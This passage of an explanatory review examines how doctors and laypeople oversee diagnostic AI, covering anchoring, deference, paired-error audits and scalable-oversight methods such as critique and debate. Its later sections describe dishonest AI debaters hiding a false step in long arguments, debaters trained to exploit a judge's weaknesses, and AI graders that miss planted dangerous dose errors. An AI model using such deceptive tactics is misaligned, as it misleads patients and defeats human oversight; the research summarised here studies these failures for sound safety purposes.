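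When doctors answered first, their diagnoses also influenced the AI's list in a way they could not see. Everett and colleagues later examined 58 of the cases, a small sample with 29 for each order. The AI's list included all three of the doctor's diagnoses in 1 case (3%) when the AI answered first, and in 14 (48%) when it had already seen the doctor's list, despite instructions to ignore it. A doctor may therefore mistake a partly copied list for independent confirmation.

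Lopez, Everett and colleagues (2026), in *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations*, gave 61 published cases to eight newer and older models in 21 configurations. Each model received a case alone, then with notes from a simulated doctor who had listed the right diagnosis, and then with notes from one who had missed it. The good notes made the models 20.4 percentage points more likely to list the right diagnosis, though they could have copied it. The bad notes made them 5.4 points less likely to list it on average, but GPT-4o lost 29.8 points and Gemini 3 Pro lost almost nothing. The bad notes also included some harmful next steps, and GPT-4o repeated 78% of those that expert raters thought could kill the patient. Telling three of the newer models that the doctor was unsure restored the accuracy they had lost.

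A patient who opens a conversation by suggesting a pulled muscle may influence a chatbot in the same way. It is safest for the person and the AI each to commit to an answer before seeing the other's. A doctor can do this by giving the AI only the facts of the case, but a patient who can't make a diagnosis can only leave out their guess.

### Good advice that doctors leave out

An overseer can also make outcomes worse by rejecting correct advice. *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024), an early trial, found that access to GPT-4 did not significantly improve doctors' reasoning. Everett and colleagues, who reused the trial's cases, report that GPT-4 alone had a median score of 92%, compared with 74% for doctors without it.

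Newer models have not closed this gap. In *First, do NOHARM* (2025, updated 2026), Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues gave 101 generalist physicians cases based on questions that primary-care doctors had sent to specialists. Each physician wrote plans for six patients: two without AI, two with access to GPT-5.4, and two with any resource they liked. Specialists had rated the possible actions by how much good or harm each would do. Access to AI improved the plans, but physicians who used it still scored lower than leading models alone.

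The chat transcripts help explain why. GPT-5.4 often recommended something appropriate that the physician then left out. If the physicians had added all of its suggestions to their plans, the combined plans would have scored higher than either the original plans or the AI's advice. So these generalists, working outside their specialty, knew useful things that the AI had not mentioned, but they did not make full use of its suggestions. They sent it an average of only 1.8 messages per case. The scores covered tests, treatment and follow-up as well as diagnosis, so they are only indirect evidence about diagnostic errors.

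Across the AI systems that Wu and colleagues tested, more than 80% of potentially severe errors were failures to recommend something the patient needed. These omissions are hard for any overseer to catch because nothing in the answer looks wrong. A specialist may notice a missing test because they would have ordered it, but a layperson has no plan of their own to compare with the AI's.

Reviews also find that doctors working with AI seldom do better than the stronger of the two alone. Amoei and colleagues cite *Human-large language model collaboration in clinical medicine*, a 2026 meta-analysis led by G. Wang, which found no reliable advantage for the team. Medical Economics reports the same conclusion from a 2025 review of 52 clinical studies. It also reports that in about three quarters of studies on the subject, people distrust algorithms even after learning that the algorithms are more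 accurate, and that this distrust is strongest among highly trained experts. Training may therefore protect doctors from some wrong advice but also make them more likely to reject correct advice.

### What experience adds

To isolate the value of experience, researchers need to give more and less experienced people the same task and the same AI errors. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes such an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues. They had 27 radiologists rate 50 mammograms on a standard scale, with suggestions that the radiologists believed came from a new AI. The first ten suggestions were right, which built trust, but 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong.

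When the AI's suggestions were correct, the least and most experienced radiologists rated similar shares of mammograms correctly (79.7% and 82.3%). When the suggestions were wrong, accuracy fell to 19.8% for the least experienced and 45.5% for the most experienced. The most experienced were then more than twice as accurate, but they still misjudged more than half of the mammograms. Testing radiologists only with correct AI suggestions would have missed this difference.

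*The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (2026), by Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, found that the format of the advice mattered too. They asked 101 American radiologists to name the disease in 20 published cases. Some worked alone, and others had advice from GPT-4 as a brief answer, a ranked list of five diagnoses with reasons, or a step-by-step explanation. When GPT-4 was wrong, radiologists followed its brief answer 25% to 31% of the time and its step-by-step explanation 30% of the time, but they followed the top diagnosis on the ranked list 63% to 80% of the time. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that people feel a list of five covers every possibility. If so, an overseer who asks an AI for alternatives should also ask what is missing from the list.

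Step-by-step explanations raised the radiologists' accuracy by 12.2 percentage points over working alone. Spitzer and colleagues believe this is because the explanations helped radiologists spot errors. But radiologists who saw only a brief answer rejected wrong answers about as often, so the explanations' advantage over brief answers probably has other causes. One is that GPT-4 was more accurate when it reasoned step by step (80% against 75%). The effects were similar across experience levels, and for generalists and subspecialists. GPT-4 alone was more accurate than any of the groups.

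Medical students in Xu and colleagues' skin experiment relied on the AI more than primary-care doctors did, which also suggests that training helps. Evidence from ordinary clinics is harder to interpret. In the Kenyan visits that Sebin and Karaman Sebin describe, clinicians left out 42% of the AI's harmful recommendations. To judge how well they distinguished good advice from bad, we would also need to know how much good advice they left out. The figure also doesn't separate doctors from clinical officers, who train for less time and treat many of Kenya's patients.

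### What 85 minutes of training can do

*Predictive AI Can Support Human Learning while Preserving Error Diversity* (He, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested a short course on 336 medical students in China who had never learned to read scans. The students attended a one-hour lecture on diagnosing lung disease and a 25-minute workshop on ten real cases. They then judged whether the nodules in 30 chest scans were cancer. The correct answers came from surgery or three years of follow-up. An AI that estimated the probability of cancer was right on 83.3% of the scans.

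Some students saw the AI's analysis only in the workshop, some only during the test, some in both, and some in neither.

| AI in the workshop | AI during the test | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| No | No | 68% |
| Yes | No | 71% |
| No | Yes | 75% |
| Yes | Yes | 81% |

He and colleagues estimate that experienced radiologists are 78% to 93% accurate on similar scans. The best group's accuracy fell within that range but was still slightly lower than that of the AI alone.

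Training with the AI made students less likely to reject its right answers but barely changed how often they rejected its wrong ones. Students who first saw the AI during the test rejected 23% of its right answers and 67% of its wrong ones, while those who had also trained with it rejected 16% and 65%. Training therefore raised the ratio of wrong answers rejected to right answers rejected, comparing these percentages, from 2.9 to about 4.1. This is still below the ratio of 5 that a person needs to improve on this AI by overruling it.

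The overall scores don't show that students who had the AI only during the test missed more cancers. They raised fewer false alarms than students who never had the AI, but their chance of recognising a cancer was 9 percentage points lower. Only students who had the AI in both the workshop and the test found more cancers, by about 5 percentage points, and the evidence for that gain is weaker.

A second experiment, with 240 other students, showed that they learned from the AI. Students who had its help with the first 15 scans got 88% of the last 15 right without it, compared with 78% for students who never had its help. The experiments were too short to show whether the skill persists.

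He and colleagues also simulated committees by drawing three students at random and taking their majority answer. Committees of students who had the AI in both phases were right 89% of the time, while the same students averaged 81% individually. The committees beat the AI's 83.3%, although no group's individual average did.

This is the best evidence that brief training can produce useful overseers, but it applies to a narrow task. The students already knew some medicine, and the AI had found and outlined the nodule for them. They only had to decide whether it was cancer. A hospital could run such a workshop for staff who check one kind of scan all day, but a patient at home would not know which training to take, because that depends on the diagnosis.

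### When the expert and the AI make the same mistake

Committees help only if their members tend to be wrong about different cases. Students who never saw the AI made many of the same mistakes as one another, so forming committees raised their accuracy only from 68% to 70%. If their errors had been independent, it would have risen to 76%. Likewise, a doctor who checks an AI helps only if the two tend to be wrong about different cases.

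Amoei and colleagues propose that hospitals measure the overlap with a paired-error audit. Clinicians diagnose a set of cases without AI, the AI diagnoses the same cases, and the hospital compares both sets of answers with the established diagnoses. The hypothetical audit described earlier breaks down like this for 1,000 cases:

| | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Clinician right | 845 | 60 |
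| Clinician wrong | 80 | 15 |

If their errors were independent, both would have been wrong in only about 7 cases instead of 15. Even someone who always knew which of the two to believe would get those 15 wrong, so the pair's accuracy cannot exceed 98.5%. With independent errors, the maximum would be 99.3%. In this example, the overlap therefore lowers the maximum by less than one percentage point and leaves plenty of room to improve on the AI's 92.5%.

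Deferring to the AI reduces that room for improvement. Working alone, the clinician would correctly diagnose 60 of the 75 cases the AI gets wrong. If clinicians adopt the AI's answer in half of those 60, both will be wrong in 45 cases instead of 15. When the two disagree, Amoei and colleagues would send the case to a second clinician who has not seen either answer. If this clinician were right in 90% of the 140 cases where only one of the two was right, accuracy would be about 97%, but the hospital would need at least 140 extra reviews.

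The audit is hard to carry out well. Amoei and colleagues suggest, as an example, that a hospital reject an AI if it and the clinician make errors on the same cases more than 1.2 times as often as chance would produce. But shared errors are so rare that small samples give unreliable results. At the error rates in the example, a clinician and AI whose errors were independent would pass only 3% of audits with 1,000 cases and 60% of those with 20,000. The hospital would also have to repeat the audit after every major update. Few hospitals could do this alone, so they would probably have to pool their cases.

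Amoei and colleagues describe a 1986 software experiment in which 27 independently written versions of a program each went through a million tests. The versions failed together much more often than expected by chance. One explanation is that some inputs are hard for every programmer, even when their programs work differently.

Some medical images seem to be hard for both AI and experienced doctors. In *When AI and Experts Agree on Error*, Cino, Mazzeo and colleagues (2026) trained five kinds of neural network to recognise skin diseases and found 823 images that all five got wrong, when chance would have produced about three at most. Six dermatologists, each with more than 20 years' experience, then judged 190 of those images and 80 that every network had got right. Their diagnoses were right 29.6% of the time on the images the networks had got wrong and 66.2% on the others. Blurred pictures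 explain some of these failures, but not all.

This is a harsh test, since an image that five networks get wrong is probably harder than one that a single AI gets wrong. But the figure is close to the earlier one for written cases, where individual physicians found the right diagnosis in 30% to 38% of the cases a language model missed. In the example of an AI that is right 95% of the time, escalation stopped helping when the expert was right on fewer than 38% of the AI's errors. An expert who works from the same photograph or description as the AI may therefore add much less than an overall accuracy of 90% suggests.

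### The gap between lay and expert overseers

One way to compare overseers is to ask how accurate an AI has to be before they start to make it worse. By the test for added safety, overseers who end up right in a share a of the cases the AI gets wrong, and wrong in a share b of those it gets right, improve accuracy only if the AI's own accuracy is below

a / (a + b)

The table gives rough values from the experiments where the calculation is possible. The rates for laypeople and for the doctors in Pakistan depend on the assumptions described earlier, and the rates for the heartbeat experiment come from different stages of that experiment.

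| Overseers and task | Right when AI wrong (a) | Wrong when AI right (b) | AI accuracy above which they do harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laypeople with written explanations, moles (Xu and colleagues) | 49% | 17% | 74% |
| Medical students without AI in training, lung scans (He and colleagues) | 67% | 23% | 74% |
| Medical students with AI in training, lung scans (He and colleagues) | 65% | 16% | 80% |
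| Doctors and final-year students, heartbeats (Schlicker and colleagues) | 58% | 10–21% | 73–85% |
| Doctors, written cases (Qazi and colleagues) | 54–62% | 9.5% | 85–87% |
| Least experienced radiologists, mammograms (*Augmentation or erosion?*) | 20% | 20% | 49% |
| Most experienced radiologists, mammograms (*Augmentation or erosion?*) | 46% | 18% | 72% |

Comparisons within a single experiment are the most reliable. Experience raised the threshold by 23 points for mammograms, and a workshop that included the AI raised it by 6 points for lung scans. Both are gains, but neither experiment included laypeople.

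The fairest comparison across experiments is between the laypeople judging moles and the students reading lung scans. Both groups chose between two possible answers, had help from an AI that was right 83.3% of the time, and were just under 70% accurate without it. The students who had not trained with the AI oversaw it no better than the laypeople did, and the students who had trained with it did somewhat better. Both groups had an image and a short lesson, unlike a patient reading a chatbot's answer.

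Comparing laypeople directly with doctors is much less reliable because their tasks were too different. In the table, laypeople appear to oversee an AI slightly better than the most experienced radiologists, which is hard to believe. A person who rejects a wrong answer about a mole is automatically right, but a radiologist who rejects a wrong rating must still choose among several others. Dratsch and colleagues also built up trust with ten correct suggestions before introducing errors, and Qazi and colleagues planted errors for half the patients. At face value, the doctors in Pakistan could improve on AIs up to 13 points more accurate than those the laypeople could improve on, but nobody knows how much of that difference comes from medical training.

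If these groups had given the final answer, none of them would have been more accurate than an AI that was right 90% of the time. However, the experts in these experiments could use only the recording, image or description that the researchers had chosen. In a clinic, a doctor who suspects a blood clot can examine the patient's leg and order a scan.

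## Whether critiques and debates between AIs can stand in for expertise

A patient at home who can't order a scan can still ask a second AI to look for mistakes in the first one's diagnosis. Researchers in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems behave as people intend, have studied this kind of help for years. They mainly worry about future systems that outperform every human expert, and call the problem of supervising such systems scalable oversight. Laypeople who use a medical chatbot already face a version of this problem, because the chatbot has far more medical knowledge than they do.

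Some researchers propose that a weaker judge can supervise a stronger system if other AIs expose the system's errors. Another AI would find the mistake in a diagnosis, and a layperson would only have to recognise it.

### Critique and debate, step by step

In critique, one AI gives an answer and a second AI, which may be a copy of the first, lists possible flaws in it. The human checks each one and decides whether to accept the answer. If the first AI blames a sore calf on a strained muscle, the critic might object that a strain doesn't explain why the patient is also short of breath.

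An AI's critique helps a non-expert only if a flaw is easier to recognise once pointed out than it is to find. That is true of a wrong date, which a reader can miss several times and then see at once. It is less clearly true of a flaw in a diagnosis, because someone who doesn't know what a strained muscle can cause may be unable to tell a good objection from a bad one. An AI told to look for flaws may also list some that don't exist. Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) point out in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* that a critique can be so hard to judge that the judge needs a critique of the critique.

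Debate, which Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed in 2018, turns this exchange into a contest. In the version that Khan and colleagues tested, two copies of an AI receive the same question and argue for opposite answers. Each writes an opening argument without seeing the other's, then reads it and responds, for three rounds in all. A judge who knows less than either debater reads the transcript and picks an answer. Because each debater is trying to win, it has a reason to expose the other's errors.

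Debate also assumes that exposing a lie is easier than defending one. In the original proposal, the debaters would narrow their disagreement to one small point, so the judge wouldn't have to weigh the whole debate. This makes the method attractive for diagnosis, because a long argument about veins and muscles might come down to whether one calf is thicker than the other, which a patient can settle with a tape measure.

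### The first experiments

To test such methods, researchers needed questions on which an AI beats non-experts but not experts. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) describes an approach called sandwiching, in which the AI's ability lies between that of non-experts and that of experts. The non-experts try to get correct answers from the AI without expert help, and researchers then judge the results against the experts' answers. For example, non-clinicians might try to get reliable medical advice from a language model trained on both medical research and a lot of misinformation.

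In their own experiment, people answered exam questions by chatting with an unreliable model in any way they liked. Many of the questions needed specialised knowledge. People alone were right 57% of the time, the model alone at most 66%, and people with the model 75%. Experts would probably have reached about 90%. On questions about a short story that people had too little time to read, the figures were 49% for people alone, 67% for the model and 77% for both together.

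Non-experts can sometimes improve on an AI by questioning it. Some asked about each possible answer in a new conversation to see whether the model would contradict itself. For the stories, they asked for quotations and looked them up in the text. But they had the advantage of learning the right answer after every question, so they could see which tactics worked. They also accepted false claims that sounded plausible. Their combined answers to the exam questions were right only 81% of the time even where confidence was highest.

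The first trials of debate were discouraging. In 2022, Alicia Parrish and colleagues found that debates of one or two turns, with arguments written by humans, did not help people answer hard questions about a text, according to *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026).

Khan and colleagues got much better results with AI debaters. The debaters could read a science-fiction story that the judges could not see, and a tool marked any quotation that matched the text as verified. Human judges who saw only the question and two possible answers were right 60% of the time, while those who read a debate were right 88% of the time. Judges with a single AI adviser, which argued for the wrong answer half the time, were right 78% of the time. Judges who could question the debaters did no better than those who only read the transcript.

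Khan and colleagues limit their conclusion to debates in which the debaters can show verified evidence. Otherwise, a debater with the wrong answer could invent a story in which it was right, and the judge could not tell. Debaters don't always have a text hidden from the judge that they can quote. According to Carro and colleagues, a 2024 study by Zachary Kenton and colleagues found that without such a text, debate did not consistently beat having the judge answer directly.

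### Debates about health and science

Two newer experiments used questions closer to medicine. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) had 68 people judge claims about COVID-19, such as whether homemade cloth masks block the virus less well than surgical ones. Half held mainstream views about the disease and half were sceptical of those views. The debaters, two copies of GPT-4o, could cite scientific sources.

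Carro and colleagues asked non-experts about ten scientific and technological developments that few people know well, such as mirror life, which would be built from mirror images of natural molecules. Each person judged one debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5. The researchers chose participants so that about half began with a false belief about the topic.

| Experiment | Questions | Accuracy without debate | Accuracy after debate | Accuracy after a single adviser |
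|---|---|---|---|---|
| Khan and colleagues | A story hidden from the judge | 60% | 88% | 78% |
| Rahman and colleagues | COVID-19 | 63% | 70% | 60% |
| Carro and colleagues | Science and technology | 41% | 58% | 49% |

Debate helped in all three experiments, but a single adviser left people slightly worse off than before in the two newer ones. Debate also turned fewer right answers into wrong ones. Among people with mainstream views in the COVID-19 experiment, this happened in 9% of debates, compared with 23% of sessions with a single adviser.

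After a debate about science, people were right only slightly more than half the time. GPT-5.2, one of the AI judges in Carro and colleagues' study, got 85% of the questions right before reading any debate, so people would have been right more often if they had used its answers.

Confidence was only a limited guide to which judgments to trust. With the hidden story, judges who were at least 75% confident were right 94% of the time. In the science experiment, people who were at least that confident were right 74% of the time, and raising the threshold to 85% hardly improved accuracy.

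### What a debate adds when the AI is usually right

The debaters in these experiments defended the right answer half the time. A good diagnostic AI would be right much more often, which changes how much the same judges can contribute.

Suppose a second AI challenges every diagnosis from the AI in the earlier example, which is right 95% of the time. If judges decided each diagnosis, and picked the right side as often as they did in these experiments regardless of which AI was right, accuracy would fall to between 58% and 88%, depending on the experiment.

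If they instead sent an expert who is right 90% of the time every case in which the challenger convinced them, the figures would be 97.8% with the judges of the hidden story, 95.3% with the COVID-19 judges and 93.6% with the science judges. So only the hidden-story judges, who could rely on verified quotations, would improve much on the AI.

In the COVID-19 results, people with a single adviser rejected its answer 37% of the time when it argued for a wrong one and 16% of the time when it argued for a right one. If they escalated the rejected answers to the same expert, accuracy would be 95.2%, almost the same as with debate. Debate makes people catch more errors, but it also makes them doubt more right answers. Judges who knew the AI's record would probably side with the challenger less often.

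### Showing evidence instead of arguments

Non-experts did best when they saw less of the AI's opinion. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, asked people to check whether sentences written by Google's Gemini were accurate. An AI fact-checker was right 87.7% of the time, and the majority vote of several people was right 80.6% of the time. But on the 280 sentences where the AI was least confident, the people were right 71% of the time and the AI 61%. Leaving those sentences to the people raised overall accuracy to 89.3%.

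Jain and colleagues then tried different kinds of AI help on the difficult sentences. The only kind that significantly improved people's accuracy was showing them the AI's search results and the passages it had quoted from web pages, without its reasoning or verdict. Although people couldn't see the AI's answers, their judgments agreed with more of its right ones, and they disagreed with its wrong ones about as often as before. The ratio of errors corrected to right answers spoiled, measured as in the earlier experiments, rose from about 2.1 to 3.1. With this help and a majority vote, overall accuracy reached 91.3%.

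A short debate, in which people read one AI argument for each verdict, did not help and was significantly worse than the evidence alone. It didn't mislead people either, and Jain and colleagues suspect that some may have ignored it. The debate had only one round, so the debaters could not answer each other.

When people with more practice did the same task in a later round, showing them evidence no longer helped. Showing them the AI's full reasoning with its verdict and confidence made them less accurate than if they had worked alone.

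A larger follow-up found evidence against the assumption that errors are easy to recognise. Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, collected judgments from 416 people on nearly 4,000 items, which ranged from factual questions to plans that an AI agent should not carry out. In one condition, an AI offered up to three possible answers in random order, with a short reason for each. When the AI's first choice was wrong but another answer on the list was right, people who chose from the list picked the right answer only 11% of the time on a test of spotting deception by AI and 16% on a test about values, which is worse than choosing from the list at random.

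Groups of three corrected 37% of the model's wrong answers without help, but only 21% with the list. They also changed fewer right answers to wrong ones when they had the list, but the ratio of corrections to new errors still fell from about 1.5 to 1.3. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* likewise reports that showing people two suggested answers helped mainly when the AI was right.

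Neither list contained a critic that attacked the AI's top answer, so these are not direct tests of critique. The evidence on critique is thinner. Jain and colleagues summarise a 2024 study of CriticGPT, an OpenAI model that looks for mistakes in computer code. It outperformed individual humans, but humans working with it did no better than CriticGPT alone. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security (2025)*, from Google DeepMind, warns that a persuasive explanation can lead people to defer to the assistant every time, which would defeat the purpose of asking a human.

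### A debate about a sore calf

In a debate about a diagnosis, one AI might argue that a man with a sore calf has strained a muscle, while another argues that he has a blood clot in a deep vein, which could travel to his lungs.

| Argument | Supports | Can the patient check it? |
|---|---|---|
| The pain began the day after a football match | Strain | Yes, from memory |
| The sore calf is 3 cm thicker than the other | Clot | Yes, with a tape measure |
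| A torn muscle can swell that much | Strain | Only in general. He can read that it happens, but not tell whether it happened to him |
| He took a ten-hour flight last week | Clot | Yes, from memory |
| A health service advises people to get urgent help if one leg swells | Clot | Yes, by finding the words on its website |
| The tenderness follows the muscle and not the vein | Strain | No. He can feel where it hurts, but doesn't know where the vein runs |
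| Taken together, the signs make a clot unlikely | Strain | No. He would have to know how often patients like him have clots |
| An ultrasound scan could show a clot, and he hasn't had one | Clot | Yes. He knows that he hasn't had a scan, and can look up what one shows |

The man can check five of the eight arguments, but not the three that would decide between the diagnoses, so he can't say who won. He still has good reason to see a doctor today, because he can conclude that his leg is swollen, that official advice is to get help, and that nobody has done the test that could settle the matter.

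The debate would be less useful if it always ended this way. An AI assigned to argue for a clot will find something to say about any sore leg, so the man's response has to depend on whether the AI's facts are true. If his calves were the same size and he hadn't travelled, the AI could still argue, correctly, that some clots cause no swelling, but he couldn't tell whether that mattered in his case. If he gave weight only to what he could check, he would usually be right to stay at home, but he would miss the occasional clot without the typical signs.

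Verified quotations were more useful in the hidden-story experiment than they would be in diagnosis, because the answer was in the story. Medical texts describe patients in general, and someone still has to decide whether the description fits a particular patient. An AI might argue that a mole has an irregular border, for example. The patient can see the border but doesn't know how irregular it must be before a dermatologist would worry. If an opposing AI replied that some harmless moles also have irregular borders, the patient would have two true statements and no way to weigh them.

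The experiments also always included a right answer among the two being debated, which can't be guaranteed for a real patient. The man might have a burst cyst behind the knee, which can cause similar swelling, instead of a strain or a clot. Two AIs could debate without ever mentioning the cyst, particularly if they are copies of the same model and overlook the same things.

Debate is better suited to software faults, because the user can often try each side's proposed fix. Khan and colleagues expect debates in other fields to need their own kinds of evidence, such as experimental data in physics. The scan serves as that evidence in the case of the man with the sore calf.

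### Arguments whose flaw nobody can find

Debate assumes that the honest side can show the judge where the other side went wrong. Beth Barnes, an alignment researcher, described in 2020 how this assumption can fail. A dishonest debater can build a long argument from many small steps, one of which is false. The honest debater may know that the conclusion is wrong but not which step is false, and so cannot show the judge the error. Researchers call this an obfuscated argument.

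Such arguments could arise often in diagnosis. An AI might list 20 findings that each count slightly against a clot and conclude that together they nearly rule one out. The mistake could be that several findings are the same fact in different words. An opposing AI might know that patients like this often have clots but be unable to identify the mistake.

Jonah Brown-Cohen and colleagues have proposed debate rules meant to limit the problem, but Carro and colleagues list this as theoretical work, not an experiment. A more practical response is to treat an unresolved debate as a warning. *Auditing medical multi-agent AI reveals risks of false consensus (2025)* recommends that when AI agents make incompatible claims about the same finding or diagnosis, a clinician should decide and the system should not smooth over the conflict. A layperson can follow this advice without finding the flaw. But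 it doesn't help if the dishonest side makes the debate look resolved, and it sends people to the doctor unnecessarily if honest debates often look unresolved too.

### Persuasive debaters on the wrong side

Another worry is that the more persuasive AI will win, whether or not it is right. Khan and colleagues found some evidence against this. They made their AIs more persuasive by having them write several arguments and keep the one most likely to convince a judge. AI judges then became more accurate in debates, because the side with the right answer gained more from the change, but less accurate when they heard from a single adviser, because an adviser with the wrong answer became better at misleading them.

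That result depends on the experiment's conditions. The debaters could quote the story, and they may have been unusually bad at arguing for falsehoods because their developers had trained them to be honest. Carro and colleagues cite a 2026 study in which AIs trained to win debates before a weaker AI judge also learned to exploit the judge's weaknesses. Human judges have weaknesses too. For example, if most people find a common illness more believable than a rare one, a debater could learn to always defend the common one.

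A jury could reduce this risk if its members have different weaknesses. When Carro and colleagues combined the judgments of small groups by a vote that gave more weight to confident members, accuracy after the debate was 65%. Discussion among the members did not improve accuracy further. A hospital could assemble such a panel, but a patient at home usually has to judge alone.

### AI graders that miss clinical errors

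A third objection is that the AI meant to expose errors may miss them. Developers already use AI models to grade medical answers, usually against a rubric, a list of what a good answer should or should not contain. Farrow, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Rubrics Fail*, tested whether such graders notice dangerous mistakes. They took AI-written answers, had another AI plant one error in each, and compared the scores before and after.

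On all three sets of medical questions, the graders most often gave the original and altered answers the same score. In one example, the grader did not distinguish a safe instruction from one with a hundredfold error in the dose. The graders did best on HealthBench, but even there they preferred the original answer only about 60% of the time, counting ties as half, compared with 50% for guessing. In about 80% of their assessments, clinical reviewers said that the error could change the diagnosis or treatment. They strongly agreed that wrong doses and wrong thresholds could do so, yet the graders were especially poor at detecting these errors.

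The main reason is that a rubric covers only what its writer anticipated. If a rubric names the drug an answer should recommend but not the dose, an answer with the wrong dose passes. Graders did better when the rubric included the specific fact the error altered.

Critics and debaters don't have to follow a rubric, so this is stronger evidence against fixed checklists than against debate. Farrow and colleagues also tried something closer to critique on 380 pairs of answers that the rubrics had failed to separate. An AI split each answer into claims and searched for evidence on each one. It flagged the planted error in about 78% of the pairs. But it also flagged at least one claim in 55% of the original answers, which had no planted error, and nobody checked how many of those flags were justified. A layperson using such a tool would have to work out which warnings mattered.

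AI graders may also be too lenient about uncertainty. *Evaluating medical AI under missing information (2026)* compared four AI graders with clinicians on 50 answers to questions that left out important facts. All four were more lenient than the stricter clinician. GPT-5.5, for example, approved 16 answers that this clinician rejected, while the reverse happened only once. Adding more AI graders did not make the results more valid.

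### Who has judged debates about diagnoses

No published study seems to have tested whether laypeople can judge a debate between AIs about a diagnosis. The COVID-19 experiment comes closest in subject, but its participants judged general claims that scientists had already settled, not a particular patient's diagnosis.

Several developers have built systems in which AIs debate medical cases, but the judge is usually also an AI. In *Dialectic-Med (2026)*, one agent defends a diagnosis, another looks for evidence against it, and a third decides whether to accept it. *Thinking Like a Clinician (2026)* has an "angel" argue for each doubtful diagnosis and a "devil" argue against it before an AI decides. *BLUEmed (2026)* uses debate to find errors in clinical notes, and its judge sees the arguments and the supporting literature but not the note itself. A lay judge would be in a similar position,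 but without the AI judge's medical knowledge.

Even clinicians find these debates hard to follow. In *Within the MDT Room* (Kuai, Xu and colleagues, 2026), eight clinicians, each with at least five years' experience, saw a system in which AI agents debated rare diseases. All eight struggled to keep track of what each agent had concluded and on what evidence. Seven said that disagreements between agents were useful but hard to find in the long transcripts. The researchers then built a display that separates evidence from conclusions and marks disagreements, and clinicians who tried it understood the debates better. A layperson would probably need at least as much help.

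Opposing advice can also make a decision feel harder. In *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions (2026)*, some clinicians who saw several treatment options from an AI were confused or uncomfortable, and one complained of getting "opposing recommendations with similar confidence". A few others, most of whom had seen a single recommendation, said the AI had made them think harder about the patient.

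A useful study with laypeople would have to differ from the existing debate experiments in three ways. The first AI should be right about as often as real diagnostic AIs are, so that the study can measure the harm from false alarms. Some cases should have a correct diagnosis that neither side defends. The judges should also be able to ask for a medical test or a doctor instead of picking a winner, as the man with the sore calf could sensibly do.

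## What happens when non-experts pass an AI diagnosis to a test or an expert

A non-expert can add safety by taking an AI diagnosis to a test or an expert that can check it. If the man with the sore calf gets an ultrasound scan, it hardly matters that he couldn't follow the debate about his leg. The escalation arithmetic at the start supports this, but it assumed an expert who was available and had time for every case. In practice, whether passing on a diagnosis helps depends largely on who or what receives it.

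### A next step decided in advance

Some health programmes decide what will follow each possible result before they screen anyone. Diabetes can damage the blood vessels of the retina, often without early symptoms, so people who have it need regular eye examinations to prevent blindness. In some clinics, staff without specialist training now carry out this examination with an AI. The operator photographs both eyes, and the software checks whether the pictures are clear enough to read. If they are, the result is either to see an eye specialist or to come back in 12 months.

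Michael Abràmoff and colleagues tested one such system, IDx-DR, at ten American primary care sites and published the results in 2018. The operators had no experience photographing eyes and received four hours of training. The system detected about 87% of patients with more than mild disease and correctly cleared about 90% of the others.

If 100 of 1,000 patients have the disease at that stage, the system would refer 87 of them at these rates, along with about 90 patients who don't have it. A specialist would then examine 177 people instead of 1,000, and about half of them would have the disease. The operator doesn't judge the diagnosis and so can't notice the 13 patients the system missed. The operator's hit rate is therefore zero by the test for added safety, although the AI needs an operator to take the photographs.

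Taking usable photographs can be difficult. Emma Beede and colleagues (2020) studied a Google system in Thai clinics where nurses took the photographs. The software rejected 21% of 1,838 photographs as too poor to grade.

Patients may also fail to reach the specialist. In a trial that Risa Wolf and colleagues published in 2024, all 81 young people with diabetes who were offered the AI examination at their clinic completed it. In the comparison group, which received a referral and information about eye care, only 22% had an eye examination within six months. In 25 of the 81, the AI found a problem that called for an eye specialist, but nine of those 25 did not see one.

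Tuberculosis programmes use AI in a similar way, but the next step is a laboratory test. A radiographer takes a chest X-ray, and software scores how likely tuberculosis is. Anyone who scores above a threshold the programme has already chosen gives a sputum sample, which a laboratory tests for the bacterium's DNA. In 2021 the World Health Organization recommended such software as an alternative to human readers for people aged 15 and over.

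Zhi Zhen Qin and colleagues tested five of these products on the X-rays of nearly 24,000 people in Dhaka, Bangladesh, and published the results the same year. With a suitable threshold, each product could have halved the number of laboratory tests while finding more than 90% of the people with tuberculosis. If 150 of 1,000 people have the disease, testing everyone finds one case for every 6.7 tests. Testing only the 500 with the highest scores finds at least 135 cases, or one for every 3.7 tests.

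In both kinds of screening, a specialist or laboratory can clear people whom the AI wrongly flagged, but people whom the AI wrongly cleared go home. The tuberculosis programme can miss fewer people by lowering its threshold for testing, but it then has to pay for more tests. A patient who is still coughing a month after a clear X-ray can also go back, which requires no knowledge of X-rays.

These are specialised image-reading systems tested under a protocol, so their accuracy is weak evidence of how accurate a chatbot would be. The protocol also removes most of the decisions that laypeople find difficult, such as which symptoms to mention, which of several diagnoses to believe and whether the case needs a specialist.

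### A doctor as the next step

A patient who takes a chatbot's diagnosis to a doctor has to make all those decisions. The doctor may be able to check the diagnosis easily, as Lauren Bannon's could with a blood test. In 2023, the American programme *Today* reported another well-known case, that of a boy who had seen 17 doctors over three years about chronic pain. His mother typed the notes from his MRI scan into ChatGPT, which suggested tethered cord syndrome, a condition in which tissue holds the spinal cord in place and stretches it. She took the suggestion to a neurosurgeon, who confirmed it from the scan.

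The mother could not have read the scan herself, but she knew her son's history, had his records and kept looking for a specialist who could check the idea. The neurosurgeon could check it using existing images, so ruling out a wrong suggestion would have taken a consultation but no new test.

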